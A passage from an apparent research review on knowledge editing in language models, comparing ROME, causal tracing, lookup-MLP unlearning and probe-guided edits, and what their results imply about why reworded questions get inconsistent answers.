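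They made each edit separately on an unedited model. The table shows the success rates, in percent, of a corrected version of ROME on Llama-3-8B. QAEdit is their own dataset of ordinary questions that the unedited model answered incorrectly.

| Dataset | Original wording, older test | Original wording, free generation | Reworded, older test | Reworded, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 99.6 | 82.0 | 97.1 | 78.9 |
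| CounterFact | 99.9 | 87.7 | 42.2 | 49.1 |
| QAEdit | 98.7 | 69.1 | 86.5 | 57.0 |

On CounterFact's reworded prompts, fewer than half the edits succeeded by either measure, compared with the 96 to 99 percent that Meng and colleagues reported. The models differ, but the main reason is probably that the scoring here is stricter. The model has to give the new object, not just prefer it to the old one.

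Much of the drop in free generation comes from what edited models write after the correct answer, rather than from failed recall. On a sample of QAEdit questions without an added instruction, ROME scored 95.4 percent when the researchers cut the output to the length of the correct answer, and 47.8 percent when generation continued until the model stopped. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, as one did with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", or added something false.

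The useful comparison for consistency is therefore between original and reworded questions in the same test. In free generation, the difference was 3.1 points on zsRE, 12.1 on QAEdit and 38.6 on CounterFact. So at least 38.6 percent of the CounterFact edits produced the new answer to the original question but not to the reworded one. CounterFact's paraphrases begin with unrelated text, which can change the hidden state at the subject, so the change in relation words may not explain the whole gap.

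Repeated edits are far more destructive than single edits. After 1,000 consecutive ROME edits, free-generation success on QAEdit was 0.1 percent in all three models tested. Single edits can still reveal how recall works, but ROME is not practical for correcting many facts one after another.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) includes a harsher test, in which the prompt states the new answer, casts doubt on it and asks the model to reconsider. A model that returns to the old answer may be deferring to the user's doubt, so the test measures resistance to pressure as well as recall.

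### The best layer to edit is not where tracing finds the fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested how well causal tracing predicts where an edit will work, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, at nine of the model's 28 layers, they measured the causal tracing effect of the MLPs around that layer and the success of a ROME edit there.

The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. It should be positive if facts are easiest to change where they are stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

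ROME's average score was above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last. Most of the 94.7 percent therefore probably reflects the contrast between the last layer and the rest, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this cannot be the only reason tracing explained so little. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or making a known one more probable. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The results were similar when they scored the edits on paraphrases.

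So causal tracing doesn't reliably show which layer to edit for a particular fact, and a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing shows where hidden states carry information about a fact, and that it correctly drew attention to the last subject position, where ROME works best on average. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that editing one layer can override what the others contribute.

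ROME's success on paraphrases shows that different wordings share a route through the subject's hidden state, but not necessarily the layer that supplied the original fact, because an edit elsewhere on the route can have the same effect.

### Editing the components that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that the choice of which components to edit makes a large difference to consistency when the format of a question changes. They edited Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning only selected components. Their lookup edits changed only early MLPs that enrich the subject. To find these MLPs for athletes, they trained classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the hidden states. The classifiers' accuracy rose quickly between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in the other models.

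Guo and colleagues compared these edits with edits to the components that causal tracing or attribution patching rated as most important for the answer. Both methods selected a mix of extraction and lookup components. For a set of CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected half or more of the parameters in the components that extract facts, but only 9 percent of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30 percent of the extraction parameters and 36 percent of the lookup ones. The study did not test an edit confined to extraction, so it does not directly compare editing the two steps.

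In one test, they trained models to stop saying that basketball players play basketball. They used one prompt format for training, then checked whether the models would still choose basketball in a multiple-choice question. Lower percentages are better in the first two columns, and MMLU is a check for general damage:

| Components trained | Says basketball, training format | Picks basketball, multiple choice | MMLU accuracy |
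|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| All components | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |

The attribution-patching edit produced an inconsistent model, which never output "basketball" in the training format but selected it in three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Training all components did nearly as well as training the lookup MLPs, so this test gives only modest support for restricting an edit to the lookup MLPs.

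The advantage was clearer when Guo and colleagues edited the model to assign a new sport to 16 or 64 individual athletes. Only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other edits by more than 40 percent in how often the model chose the new sport.

The other edits failed to carry over because much of the original information remained in the models' hidden states. After edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching, classifiers could still read an athlete's original sport from the early layers with almost perfect accuracy. The lookup edits removed much more of this information and made the old facts harder to bring back. When Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, the models recovered up to 63 percent of the other half after causal-tracing edits, but only about 20 percent after lookup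 edits. Edits to all components, or to randomly chosen ones, did about as well as lookup edits on this retraining test.

The evidence is weaker for the small changes of wording that ParaRel measures. On CounterFact paraphrases, lookup edits generally had the highest success, but editing random components worked better when the researchers edited the facts in several batches. In a separate experiment, they compared edits of equal size by setting selected weights to zero instead of retraining them. Lookup edits again did better on multiple choice, but paraphrases showed no significant difference. The multiple-choice questions listed the possible answers and came with solved examples, so they differed from the training prompt in much more than wording.

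Guo and colleagues also left attention out of their lookup edits, although some heads after layer 2 affected how well a classifier could read the sport. Since Choe and colleagues found that early attention matters more in Qwen models, MLP-only edits might transfer less well to those models.

### Editing to make answers agree

Editing can also aim at consistency itself, without replacing any fact. When Yang, Chen and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected components in LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the effect on questions about capitals and sports was small. On three classification tasks, the results varied more. The table gives average accuracy in percent, followed by its standard deviation across instructions:

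| Task | Unedited | Edited | Fine-tuned on rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 67.2 ± 5.4 | 68.6 ± 4.5 | 80.1 ± 2.4 |
| Is a review positive? | 85.7 ± 4.9 | 89.9 ± 4.5 | 91.4 ± 1.9 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 46.4 ± 10.6 | 57.5 ± 5.1 | 81.8 ± 3.9 |

The largest improvement was on yes-or-no questions, where the unedited model did worse than random guessing. The edit may have helped the model produce the right kind of answer. The test sets include extra prompts on which the unedited model had changed its answer, so its scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary prompts.

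The gains depended on the strength of the edit. On the review task, multiplying the shift by 3 instead of the usual 5 reduced the standard deviation to 3.0, but multiplying it by 7 raised it to 5.1, slightly above the unedited model's. Multiplying it by 9 lowered accuracy to 83.5 percent and raised the standard deviation to 7.5. Editing 25 components gave the best accuracy on this task, and editing 35 or more lowered it.

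At the normal strength, side effects were small. After an edit for the paraphrase task, scores on news classification, film reviews and two summarisation tasks changed by less than a point. Yang, Chen and colleagues did not check whether the edit affected unrelated facts. The method takes about 0.1 hours of computing time, compared with about 2 for fine-tuning. But applying it to an already fine-tuned model made almost no difference.

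### Does an accurate probe find a cause?

Yang, Chen and colleagues used classifiers called linear probes to choose components. They assumed that a component whose outputs predict disagreement is probably responsible for it.

A linear probe is poorly suited to this, because it cannot directly compare two answers. Suppose that an attention head's output is 1 when the model is about to say "positive" and −1 when it is about to say "negative". For a pair of prompts with outputs x and y, the probe calculates a score

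ax + by + c

and predicts agreement if the score is high enough. The answers agree if the outputs are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the average score of these two pairs is c. The answers disagree if the outputs are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and their average score is also c. So no choice of a, b and c can separate the two groups, even though this head's output reveals the answer exactly.

An accurate probe must be using something else, such as signs that a particular review is hard to classify. A head could carry such signs without causing the model to change its answer. The probes may therefore have found information about how close a decision is, which would fit the idea that rewording changes answers that have only a small lead.

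Comparison with random edits is better evidence. On the paraphrase task, applying the same kind of edit to random components lowered accuracy from 67.2 to 61.5 percent and made it vary more across instructions. Shifting the chosen components in random directions also lowered accuracy and increased its variation. So the selected components and directions worked better than arbitrary ones, at least on this task.

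Editing other components might work equally well. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examined edits that make a model more truthful, which earlier work had also used probes to guide. The researchers picked 24 attention heads at random and searched for the best possible edit to each one alone. Five of these single-head edits were as effective as editing 16 heads, yet none of the five heads had a high probe accuracy. An effective edit to a head is therefore weak evidence that the model normally handles the behaviour there. Yang, Chen and colleagues did not search for the best edit to their random components, so their comparison does not rule out equally good alternatives.

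### Which step do the edits point to?

Edits to MLPs at the subject support the view that different wordings of a question share the lookup step. ROME uses one prompt to choose the new value, but the edit often changes the model's answers to other prompts too. Guo and colleagues' edits to the lookup step carry over even to multiple-choice questions. If fine-tuning strengthens the right answer in the subject's hidden state, it could therefore make a model more consistent across many wordings and question formats.

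The failed edits help explain why two wordings get different answers in the first place, which a shared step does not. After the attribution-patching edits, early layers still contained the athletes' original sports, and the models gave different answers in different formats. The edits had mainly changed how the models used the fact in the training format. This is causal evidence that training can create inconsistency while leaving much of the lookup intact. It agrees with the context-state experiments by Jang and colleagues. It also makes it more plausible that damaged extraction can cancel a gain in enrichment, which is the second half of the explanation by Fierro and colleagues.

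The first half of that explanation is still harder to support. A ROME edit is much stronger than anything instruction tuning is likely to do to a single fact, since it changes the subject's output vector until the model almost certainly predicts the new object. Such a strong edit survives many rewordings, but this does not show that a modest rise in associated words would do the same. The edits by Yang, Chen and colleagues changed outputs at the last position, where the model has already combined the subject and the relation, so we cannot tell whether their small gains came from a clearer relation signal or better extraction.

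Fact amplification, one of the editing goals that Hase and colleagues tried, comes closer to what is missing. It raises the probability of a correct answer the model already gives. Researchers could apply such an edit to LLaMA-7b, using one wording to strengthen "Sweden" in Lindgren's hidden state by about as much as instruction tuning does. They could then measure ParaRel consistency on the other wordings and ask unrelated questions about Lindgren, to check that the model had not started to say "Sweden" whenever her name appeared.
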